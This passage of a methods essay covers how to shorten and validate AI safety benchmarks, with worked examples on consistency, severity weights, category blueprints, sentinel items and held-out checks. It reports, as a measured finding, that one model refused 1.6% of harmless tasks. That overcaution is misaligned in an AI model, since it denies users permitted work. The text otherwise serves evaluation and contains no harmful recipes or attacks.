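Results also depend on the set-up, even at a temperature of zero. Pall reran 11 of the models with a single limit on answer length for all of them, though the service that ran the model also changed for some. Ten models' scores moved by up to 4.2 percentage points, or about 17 items, and the other model's score moved by 10.6 points.

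*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency directly. Its 136 families of four similar prompts test simple skills, such as counting objects in a picture, and each of 18 models answered every prompt six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their probability of getting all of 16 responses right, four to each prompt in a family, averaged 86%.

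The strict measure penalizes occasional errors heavily. If a model answers a prompt correctly on five of six tries, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four tries contain no error, so its estimated chance of four correct answers is one third. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest came from prompts that it failed on only some tries. Testing each prompt once would reveal all the consistent failures but might miss occasional ones.

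Passing one prompt was also weak evidence that a model would pass its close variants. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three prompts caused few errors. A safety benchmark with one prompt for each hazard could easily contain one of the three prompts that models pass instead of the one they fail.

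These percentages come from tasks that have little to do with safety, and they are not general failure rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least one model in a trial panel had failed. This filter was more likely to keep prompts that models fail often. For most of the variants, seven models had four tries each, so a prompt that models fail 1% of the time had only a 25% chance of being kept. Even a benchmark built to measure reliability on easy tasks therefore left out most of the prompts on which failures are rare.

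Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its tries, a behaviour that safety benchmarks do measure, although all the tasks were harmless. The refusals affected only 4.4% of the families, so an evaluator who tried a few harmless prompts once each would probably not have seen any.

Requiring consistency can also make a saturated test useful for ranking again. The five best models were within 2.2 percentage points of one another on single tries but 11.9 points apart on the strict measure. Some of that increase is arithmetic, because small differences grow when all 16 answers must be correct. The margins of error also roughly tripled or quadrupled, but the gap grew more than fivefold, so the strict measure separated these models somewhat better.

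If an evaluator can collect only 299 responses and wants to bound the average failure rate in a domain, 299 different prompts with one response each are better than 30 prompts with ten responses each. Each response then samples both a new prompt and the randomness in the model's answer, provided that the temperature matches real use. Repetition is necessary when the claim is about a particular prompt, or when experts can write only a few prompts about a rare hazard, but 299 passes on one prompt bound the failure rate for that prompt alone.

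### Severity

A failure rate counts all failures equally, so a model that gives instructions for a weapon once would rank as safer than a model that writes three mild insults.

Giving grave items more weight can make a model that fails any one of them miss the standard, but this gets harder as the benchmark includes more items on the gravest hazards. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and a model needs 95% of the available points. If one item is grave, six times the usual weight is enough. If ten are grave, each needs more than nine times the usual weight. If 20 are grave, no weight is large enough, because each can count for at most a twentieth of the total.

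Separate limits for each hazard don't have this problem. Hambleton and Novick similarly recommended that schools set a separate cut-off score for each skill. They also showed how the decision to pass or fail a student should depend on how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose wrongly passing a student is eight times as bad as wrongly failing one, and the probability that the student has mastered the skill is 85%. Passing the student has an expected loss of 8 × 0.15 = 1.2, and failing the student has an expected loss of 0.85. The teacher should therefore fail the student, even though the student has probably mastered the skill. Passing is better only when the probability of mastery exceeds 8/9, or about 89%.

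The same rule shows how much testing a hazard needs. In the table, a model is acceptable if it fails less than 1% of requests. The figures are for a model that has passed every prompt so far and an evaluator who, before testing, considered all failure rates from 0 to 100% equally likely.

| Cost of wrongly approving a model, relative to wrongly rejecting one | Certainty needed | Prompts passed without a failure |
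|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 68 |
| 8 | 89% | 218 |
| 100 | 99% | 459 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 687 |

For the most serious hazards, a 1% limit may be too loose. A model that receives a million requests involving these hazards and fails 1% of them gives 10,000 harmful answers. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires about ten times as many prompts, whereas raising the relative weight of a wrong approval from 100 to 1,000 requires only one and a half times as many.

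An evaluator can't test every category this thoroughly. Testing all 314 AIR-Bench categories with 299 prompts each would take 93,886 prompts, but testing ten grave hazards would take only 2,990. Hambleton and Novick described the same choice between measuring a few skills precisely and measuring many roughly, and said that nobody had yet found a satisfactory way to divide the testing time. The severity of some hazards is at least a reason to give them more of it.

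Testing several hazards also makes it harder for good models to pass. A model that fails 0.1% of requests about each of ten hazards would pass all 2,990 prompts only 5% of the time. With 473 prompts per hazard and one failure allowed in each, it would meet all ten limits 42% of the time. The evaluator needs even larger samples, or looser limits for some hazards, to approve such a model reliably.

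Whatever the limit, someone should read each failure on a grave hazard, because the same fail mark could mean a vague outline or a working recipe. Selecting items for discrimination can hide the working recipe. If only one calibration model gives it out, the item provides hardly any information about how the others rank, so a short test built to rank the models would probably leave it out.

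## What to optimize instead, and how to check a shortened benchmark

Before choosing a selection rule, an evaluator has to decide what the score is for.

| Use of the score | What to optimize |
|---|---|
| Ranking models | Information about the models being compared, subject to a blueprint |
| Deciding whether a model meets a standard | Precision at the cut score, separately for each hazard that has its own limit |
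| Estimating how often a model fails | A random sample from every category, weighted by exposure and severity |

### Ranking models within a blueprint

Fisher information is still a good quantity to maximize for a ranking, as long as a blueprint controls where the items come from. Let *x* be 1 for an item that goes into the test and 0 for an item that stays out. The evaluator then has to

$$\text{maximize } \sum_i I_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = n \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{i \in c} x_i \ge n_c \text{ for every category } c$$

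Here *I*ᵢ is the information item *i* provides about the models being ranked, *n* is the length of the test, and *n*<sub>c</sub> is the smallest number of items the blueprint allows for category *c*.

An invented pool has seven items. Three fraud prompts provide 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5 units of information, two weapons prompts provide 0.6 and 0.4, and two privacy prompts provide 0.5 and 0.3. Without a blueprint, the best four items are the three fraud prompts and the stronger weapons prompt, which total 5.9 units and give a standard error of 0.41. If a blueprint requires at least one item from every category, a privacy prompt replaces the third fraud prompt, the total falls to 4.9 units and the standard error rises to 0.45. Adding the third fraud prompt back as a fifth item raises the total to 6.4 units, so one extra prompt is enough to cover every category without losing precision.

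If the categories don't overlap, the evaluator can solve this by hand. They take the required number of items from each category, choosing the most informative, and then fill the remaining places with the most informative items left. Categories in real blueprints usually overlap, because each prompt has a kind of harm, a language and a style of attack. The evaluator may also want at most one item from each group of rewordings. A pool of 100 items has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, too many to check one by one, but integer programming software is designed for problems like this, where each item is either included or left out.

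Quotas can still fail if the evaluator measures every item's discrimination against one pooled trait. The privacy prompts with the highest discrimination would then be the ones that behave most like the fraud prompts, such as a request for someone's address inside a jailbreak. Calculating each item's information about its own category's trait works better, as does choosing at random in categories with too few items to fit a separate trait. Adding up information over all the models can also produce a selection with most items at about the same difficulty. An evaluator can prevent this by calculating the total information at several trait levels and maximizing the smallest total.

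Calculating item information isn't always worth the effort. On AIR-Bench, random subsets caught up with selected ones at about 50 items, but on Anthropic Red Team, Spagliardi and colleagues found that adaptive selection was still slightly better at 260 items (a rank correlation of 0.97 against 0.96). If past results show that random subsets do about as well at the planned length, an evaluator can draw items at random within each category.

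### Deciding whether a model meets a standard

For a pass decision, the evaluator keeps the same constraints but calculates the information at the cut score, as van der Linden proposed. An item with a discrimination of *a* = 2 and a difficulty at the cut score adds 1 unit of information, so 16 such items give a standard error of 0.25. A model whose ability is 0.5 above the cut score would be about two standard errors from it.

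If the standard sets separate limits for several hazards, each hazard needs its own cut score and its own 16 items. A single total would let a model offset failures on weapons with passes on fraud. If the limit is a failure rate, such as 1% of requests, the evaluator needs a random sample. A trait estimate is a poor basis for that decision because converting it to a rate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

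### Estimating how often a model fails

The expected harm per request is the sum, over all categories, of the category's share of real requests (its exposure), its severity, and the model's failure rate, multiplied together:

$$H = \sum_c e_c\, s_c\, p_c$$

The evaluator estimates each category's failure rate *p* from a random sample of its prompts. The exposure *e* and severity *s* come from outside the test. The table uses invented figures to compare three ways of dividing 600 prompts among three categories.

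| Category | Share of requests | Severity | True failure rate | In proportion to requests | Equal numbers | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 90% | 1 | 2% | 540 | 200 | 260 |
| Privacy | 9.9% | 3 | 5% | 59 | 200 | 134 |
| Weapons | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 1 | 200 | 206 |
| Standard error of *H* | | | | 0.100 | 0.0122 | 0.0118 |

The true value of *H* is 0.043. Sampling in proportion to requests gives only one weapons prompt, and the estimate is near 0.03 or 1.03 depending on its result. With equal numbers of prompts per category, the standard error is about an eighth as large. The best allocation makes the number of prompts in each category proportional to *es*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), but it requires knowing the failure rates in advance and is hardly better than equal numbers. An evaluator can therefore sample the categories equally and apply the weights when calculating the score.

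An evaluator can also focus a random sample on difficult prompts without biasing the result, as long as they know each prompt's chance of selection and correct for it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for saturated benchmarks. It uses a small number of responses to estimate which regions of the input tend to cause failures, samples those regions more heavily, and reweights the results. For models that fail between 0.01% and 0.1% of the time, the standard error was about 1% of the estimated rate.

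For instance, suppose 1% of a domain's prompts use a disguise that fools a model 5% of the time, and the model handles all other prompts safely. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would include about ten disguised ones, and the evaluator would probably see no failures. If half of the 1,000 prompts were disguised instead, the model would fail on about 25. Multiplying the 5% failure rate on disguised prompts by their 1% share of the domain gives the correct overall failure rate of 0.05%.

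The guarantee about the rest of the domain is much weaker. If the model passes all 500 undisguised prompts, we can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 0.6% of such prompts.

### Content balancing in adaptive tests

An adaptive test chooses items as it runs, so the blueprint has to guide each choice. Leung, Chang and Hau, in *Computer Adaptive Testing*, discuss a popular method that Kingsbury and Zara proposed in 1989. Before each item, the algorithm finds the category whose share of the test so far is furthest below its target and picks the most informative item from that category. Suppose the targets are 50% fraud, 30% privacy and 20% weapons, and the first ten items are six on fraud, three on privacy and one on weapons. Weapons is ten percentage points short, so the next item is the most informative weapons prompt at the model's estimated level.

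In simulations with different test lengths and limits on how often the test could reuse an item, Leung and colleagues compared this method with two variants. The choice of method had no systematic effect on measurement efficiency. This suggests that evaluators can use the simplest version, but it doesn't show how much balancing reduces efficiency compared with no balancing.

Choosing one item at a time can leave a place that no item in the pool can fill if the constraints overlap. For example, the last place might need a weapons prompt that is in French and uses role-play, and the pool might not contain one. The shadow test approach avoids this by assembling a complete test before each choice that satisfies the whole blueprint and includes the items already given. The algorithm gives the model the most informative new item from this shadow test, then assembles another after the response.

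*Multidimensional adaptive testing with constraints on test content* applies this approach to tests of several traits. The developer can declare some of the traits a nuisance, so that the algorithm doesn't select items to measure them. A safety evaluator could treat general capability this way, so that the algorithm doesn't favor prompts for revealing which models are more capable.

For a test as short as six items, the blueprint has to use much broader groups of harms than AIR-Bench's 314 categories.

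### Sentinel items

If every model refuses a request for a nerve agent recipe, the prompt has zero discrimination, and the selection rules above would drop it unless the blueprint required it. An evaluator can keep such a prompt as a sentinel item, which is an item kept despite zero discrimination because a failure on it would matter. To keep the sentinels in the benchmark, the evaluator sets *x* = 1 for each of them in the optimization. Sentinels should not count toward the trait estimate, and the evaluator should report every failure on them separately.

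The evaluator can confirm that an unsafe model would fail a sentinel by running the sentinel on a model without safety training, or on one trained to comply with harmful requests.

The number of sentinels needed depends on the failure rate they should detect. If an update makes a model answer 10% of the prompts it used to refuse, 22 sentinels chosen at random from those prompts have a 90% chance of including at least one failure. Detecting a failure rate of 1% with the same probability takes 230. A small set of sentinels can therefore detect broad regressions, but it can't replace a proper sample for a grave hazard. It also makes sense to keep some sentinels across editions for comparison and to draw others fresh so that developers can't train on them.

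Ling and colleagues suggest that updated editions of established benchmarks drop items that are flawed, redundant, too easy or weakly discriminating. Comparisons between strong models would then take fewer items and show the differences between them more clearly. An evaluator can follow that advice for the part of a test that ranks models and still keep a separate set of sentinel items.

A single test can serve all these purposes if its parts stay separate. For instance, an evaluator with 300 prompts might choose 50 for how informative they are, subject to a blueprint, draw 220 at random from the categories, and keep 30 as sentinels. Only the 220 random prompts would count toward the failure rate.

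### A balanced test from the invented pool

The earlier pool has 60 items for trait A and 20 each for B and C. In a test with 13 items for each trait, each item's covariance with the total score is 1 + 12(0.30) + 26(0.06) = 6.16, so the standard deviation of the total is √(39 × 6.16) = 15.5.

Each of the 13 A items has a covariance of 21.1 with the full benchmark's score, and each of the other 26 items has a covariance of 11.5, for a total of 573.3. Dividing this total by the product of the two scores' standard deviations gives the correlation with the full benchmark, 573.3 / (15.5 × 41.5) = 0.89. The other values in the table come from the formulas used for the earlier tests.

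| Test | Items from A, B and C | Coefficient alpha | Correlation with the full benchmark | Correlation with A + B + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest item-total correlations | 40, 0, 0 | 0.945 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Balanced | 13, 13, 13 | 0.860 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Full benchmark | 60, 20, 20 | 0.952 | 1 | 0.90 |

An evaluator who required a correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark would accept the test that measures only A and reject the balanced one.

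The full benchmark is unbalanced too, but its extra items help if the evaluator weights the three traits equally. Averaging the items within each trait and then adding the three averages raises its correlation with the target from 0.90 to 0.97.

The balanced test's plain total isn't better for every target. If the developers wanted A to count for 60% and B and C for 20% each, that total would correlate with the target at 0.87, slightly less than the all-A test's 0.89. Weighting the three averages 60, 20 and 20 raises the balanced test's correlation to 0.94. Someone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the score from a balanced test, but not from one that has no B or C items.

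### Evidence on constrained selection

Dirir (1993), in *The effects of dimensionality and item selection methods*, tested balanced selection for pass-or-fail decisions. He simulated 1,000 people answering pools of 200 items. Every item measured the same main trait, and each quarter of a pool also measured one of four side traits. He built 40-item tests from the items that were most informative at the cut score, taking ten items from each quarter in one version and about 63% of the items from a single quarter in another.

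The table shows how often the pass-or-fail decision matched a person's true level on the main trait, averaged over five simulations with moderately discriminating items.

| Strength of the side traits | Random items | Most informative | Most informative, balanced | Most informative, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| Moderate | 88.5% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 88.5% |
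| As strong as the main trait | 80.5% | 81.9% | 83.0% | 78.2% |

Balance made no difference when there were no side traits. When the side traits were as strong as the main trait, the balanced test led to correct decisions 4.8 percentage points more often than the unbalanced one, a difference of about six standard errors. In that case, unbalanced selection did worse than random selection, even though its items were chosen for their information.

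The balanced test beat unconstrained selection by only 1.1 points, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance with five simulations. In another condition, with less discriminating items and a lower cut score, unconstrained selection did slightly better. Dirir's simulated pools were already balanced, with 50 items for each side trait, so unconstrained selection was unlikely to favour one of them. The study therefore shows how much harm imbalance does, but not how often selection causes it. It also treats the side traits as a nuisance. In a safety benchmark, they could be hazards that the test is supposed to measure, and missing them would do more damage.

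Dirir also used real data from a professional licensing examination with six content categories. With 40 items from a pool of 130, the standard error at the cut score was 0.28 when items were chosen only for information and 0.29 when the test also had to match the content categories. From these rounded figures, about three more items would make up the difference. The balanced test agreed with decisions based on another 100 questions from the same examination 85.0% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the test chosen only for information and 81.0% for random items within categories. The gain of 0.8 points is too small to show that balancing helped, but balancing didn't lower agreement. One trait explained these responses well, so the quotas had little to correct.

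For AI benchmarks, the best evidence on how much quotas reduce agreement with the full benchmark comes from Kjorvezir and colleagues, who compared 1,000 random subsets with quotas to 1,000 without, of the same size. Giving every category an equal share, as far as its size allowed, lowered the average rank correlation with the full benchmark from 0.992 to 0.990 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.980 to 0.979 on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. It made no difference on Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark. These subsets kept roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts, so the reduction could be larger for very short tests.

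Their results also support using category labels rather than similar wording. On MMLU-Pro, a discarded prompt and the most similarly worded prompt that the method kept gave the same result for 64.2% of models, barely more than the 64.0% for other pairs with the same category and difficulty. Kjorvezir and colleagues warn that heavy pruning may remove rare but important capabilities, and that this matters most for safety evaluation.

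A selection rule that rewards coverage without enforcing it can leave a test very lopsided. *MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) tests whether AI agents misuse stored information, for example by revealing one user's data to another, using 24 scripted episodes for each of five risks. Its selection rule adds three quantities: agreement with the full ranking, the share of risks covered, and success in identifying the two worst models.

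With 24 of the 120 episodes, the rule reached a rank correlation of 0.975 and covered all five risks. Choosing the episodes on which the models disagreed most gave the same results. Sampling evenly across the risks also covered all five, but its rank correlation averaged only 0.70, so balance alone didn't preserve the ranking. Only five models were ranked, all small, so these correlations are very imprecise.

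A further check exposed a weakness in this measure of coverage, which counts a risk as covered even if only one episode tests it. Jiang and colleagues left out the smallest model and selected 24 episodes using the other four models. The subset counted as covering all five risks, but 20 of its episodes involved conflicting memories and the other four risks had one episode each. One of those four was leaking data between users, and the omitted model had failed 23 of the 24 leakage episodes in the full benchmark. That model's average score was higher on the subset (0.81) than on the full benchmark (0.78).

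A required minimum of four episodes per risk would have prevented this. In a sum of several goals, like this one or the one Zhu and colleagues used to build their image benchmark, a large gain in separability can compensate for a loss of coverage, which a minimum count doesn't allow.

### Objections to blueprints

People disagree about how to divide up the risks of AI, and a blueprint depends on some division. Leaving out the blueprint doesn't settle the disagreement, because the selected test then has whatever proportions the pool and the selection rule produce. An evaluator can label the items under two competing classifications and require a minimum number of items for each category in both. This works if the classifications cover much the same hazards and differ mainly in how they group them. It can't help with a hazard missing from both, so some prompts should come from outside sources,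 such as incident reports or open-ended attacks by testers.

Quotas reduce precision, but usually only slightly. In one of the studies above, they raised the standard error by about 0.01, and in another they lowered the rank correlation by at most 0.002. The loss becomes serious when the blueprint has more categories than the test has room for. The evaluator then has to merge categories or lengthen the test.

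Expert weights are harder to defend, because two reasonable experts could disagree by a factor of ten about how much worse a weapons failure is than a fraud failure. But a plain average also contains weights. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that averaging over questions gives the most influence to whichever difficulty level has the most questions. They compared the difficulty distributions of 25 benchmarks with an even spread. For ten of them, matching an even spread would mean moving the questions by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range.

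They also prove that an even spread of questions across the difficulty scale is the best default when the evaluator doesn't know where on that scale two models differ. With any other spread, the difference could lie mainly where the benchmark has few questions, and the score would understate it. This supports equal category weights when the evaluator has no information about exposure or severity. But the effect of equal weights depends on how the classification divides the categories. For example, splitting weapons into chemical, biological and nuclear would triple their weight.

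It is better to report how much the conclusion depends on the weights. Suppose model X passes 95% of fraud prompts and 90% of weapons prompts, and model Y passes 90% and 97%. X has the higher score only if fraud gets more than 58% of the weight. Readers who give weapons at least half the weight will therefore rank Y as safer, even if they disagree on the exact figure.

Such reversals may be common among leading models. Wang split 12 capability benchmarks into two random halves 500 times, and in 92% of the trials the best model on one half was not the best on the other. On average, 2.8 of the top five models differed between the halves. Many of the models had very similar scores, so some changes at the top were inevitable, and none of the benchmarks measured safety. Still, the result suggests that an evaluator shouldn't name a single safest model without testing other weightings.

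### Checking the shortened test

The easiest check is to compare the number of items in each category with the blueprint, which requires no new model responses. The evaluator should look at each category's share of the items, not only at whether the category appears. The subset with 20 episodes for one risk and 1 for each of the other four included every risk, but the normalized entropy of its shares was only 0.42, where 1 means equal shares. Entropy is useful only if the blueprint calls for equal shares. Otherwise, the evaluator should compare each category's share with its target and with its share in random subsets of the same size.

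Next, the evaluator should test whether the short test recovers the score for each category. In the invented pool, the balanced test and the all-A test agreed about equally well with the full benchmark, but this check separates them. The balanced test's 13 B items correlate at 0.80 with the seven B items left out of it, while the all-A test correlates with the same seven items at only 0.17. The check should use only the left-out items, because a correlation with all 20 B items would partly compare the 13 items with themselves and give 0.97. A category with only two items would have a reliability of about 0.46, so the evaluator shouldn't report a separate score for it.

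The evaluator should then repeat these comparisons on models not used in the selection. The ten random models that Spagliardi and colleagues held out each time could include models closely related to the calibration models. A harder test is to leave out all of one developer's models, select the items again, and check the results on the omitted models. Another is to select items using only models released before a certain date and test them on later ones. Ling and colleagues recommend testing compressed benchmarks on newly released models and refreshing them when their coverage or discrimination declines. This requires running the full benchmark on some new models, perhaps one in ten, which reduces the savings.

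If the evaluator then replaces items, the new edition should keep a representative set of the old ones. Scores on these shared items show whether a model has improved or the new edition is just easier for it.

None of these checks can show that the full benchmark was a good target. To test that, the evaluator needs to compare both the short test and the full benchmark with a safety outcome from outside the benchmark, such as confirmed incidents per million requests or the success rate of independent attackers. If the outcome in the invented example were a perfect measure of A + B + C, the all-A test would correlate with it at 0.66 and the balanced test at 0.94. With 30 models, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.39 to 0.82 and 0.88 to 0.97, so the evaluator could tell the two tests apart. The full benchmark would correlate with the outcome at 0.90, but its interval of about 0.80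 to 0.95 would be too wide to distinguish it from the balanced test.

Real outcomes are much noisier. If half the variance in incident rates were random, the correlations would fall to about 0.47 and 0.66, and we would need many more models to be sure of the difference. Incident rates also depend on who uses a model and how carefully its developer looks for problems. A weak correlation with incidents is therefore not enough to reject a test, but a short test that predicts incidents clearly worse than the full benchmark does has probably lost something important.

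Finally, the evaluator should publish a list of the removed items, with each item's category, pass rate, discrimination and reason for removal. Readers could then see whether an item was removed because its scoring was wrong, because it repeated another item, or only because every model passed it. They could also count the removals in each category and rebuild the test under a different blueprint. For prompts that are hazardous or might be reused as sentinels, the list can replace the text with an identifier and a short description, and an outside auditor can hold the full version.
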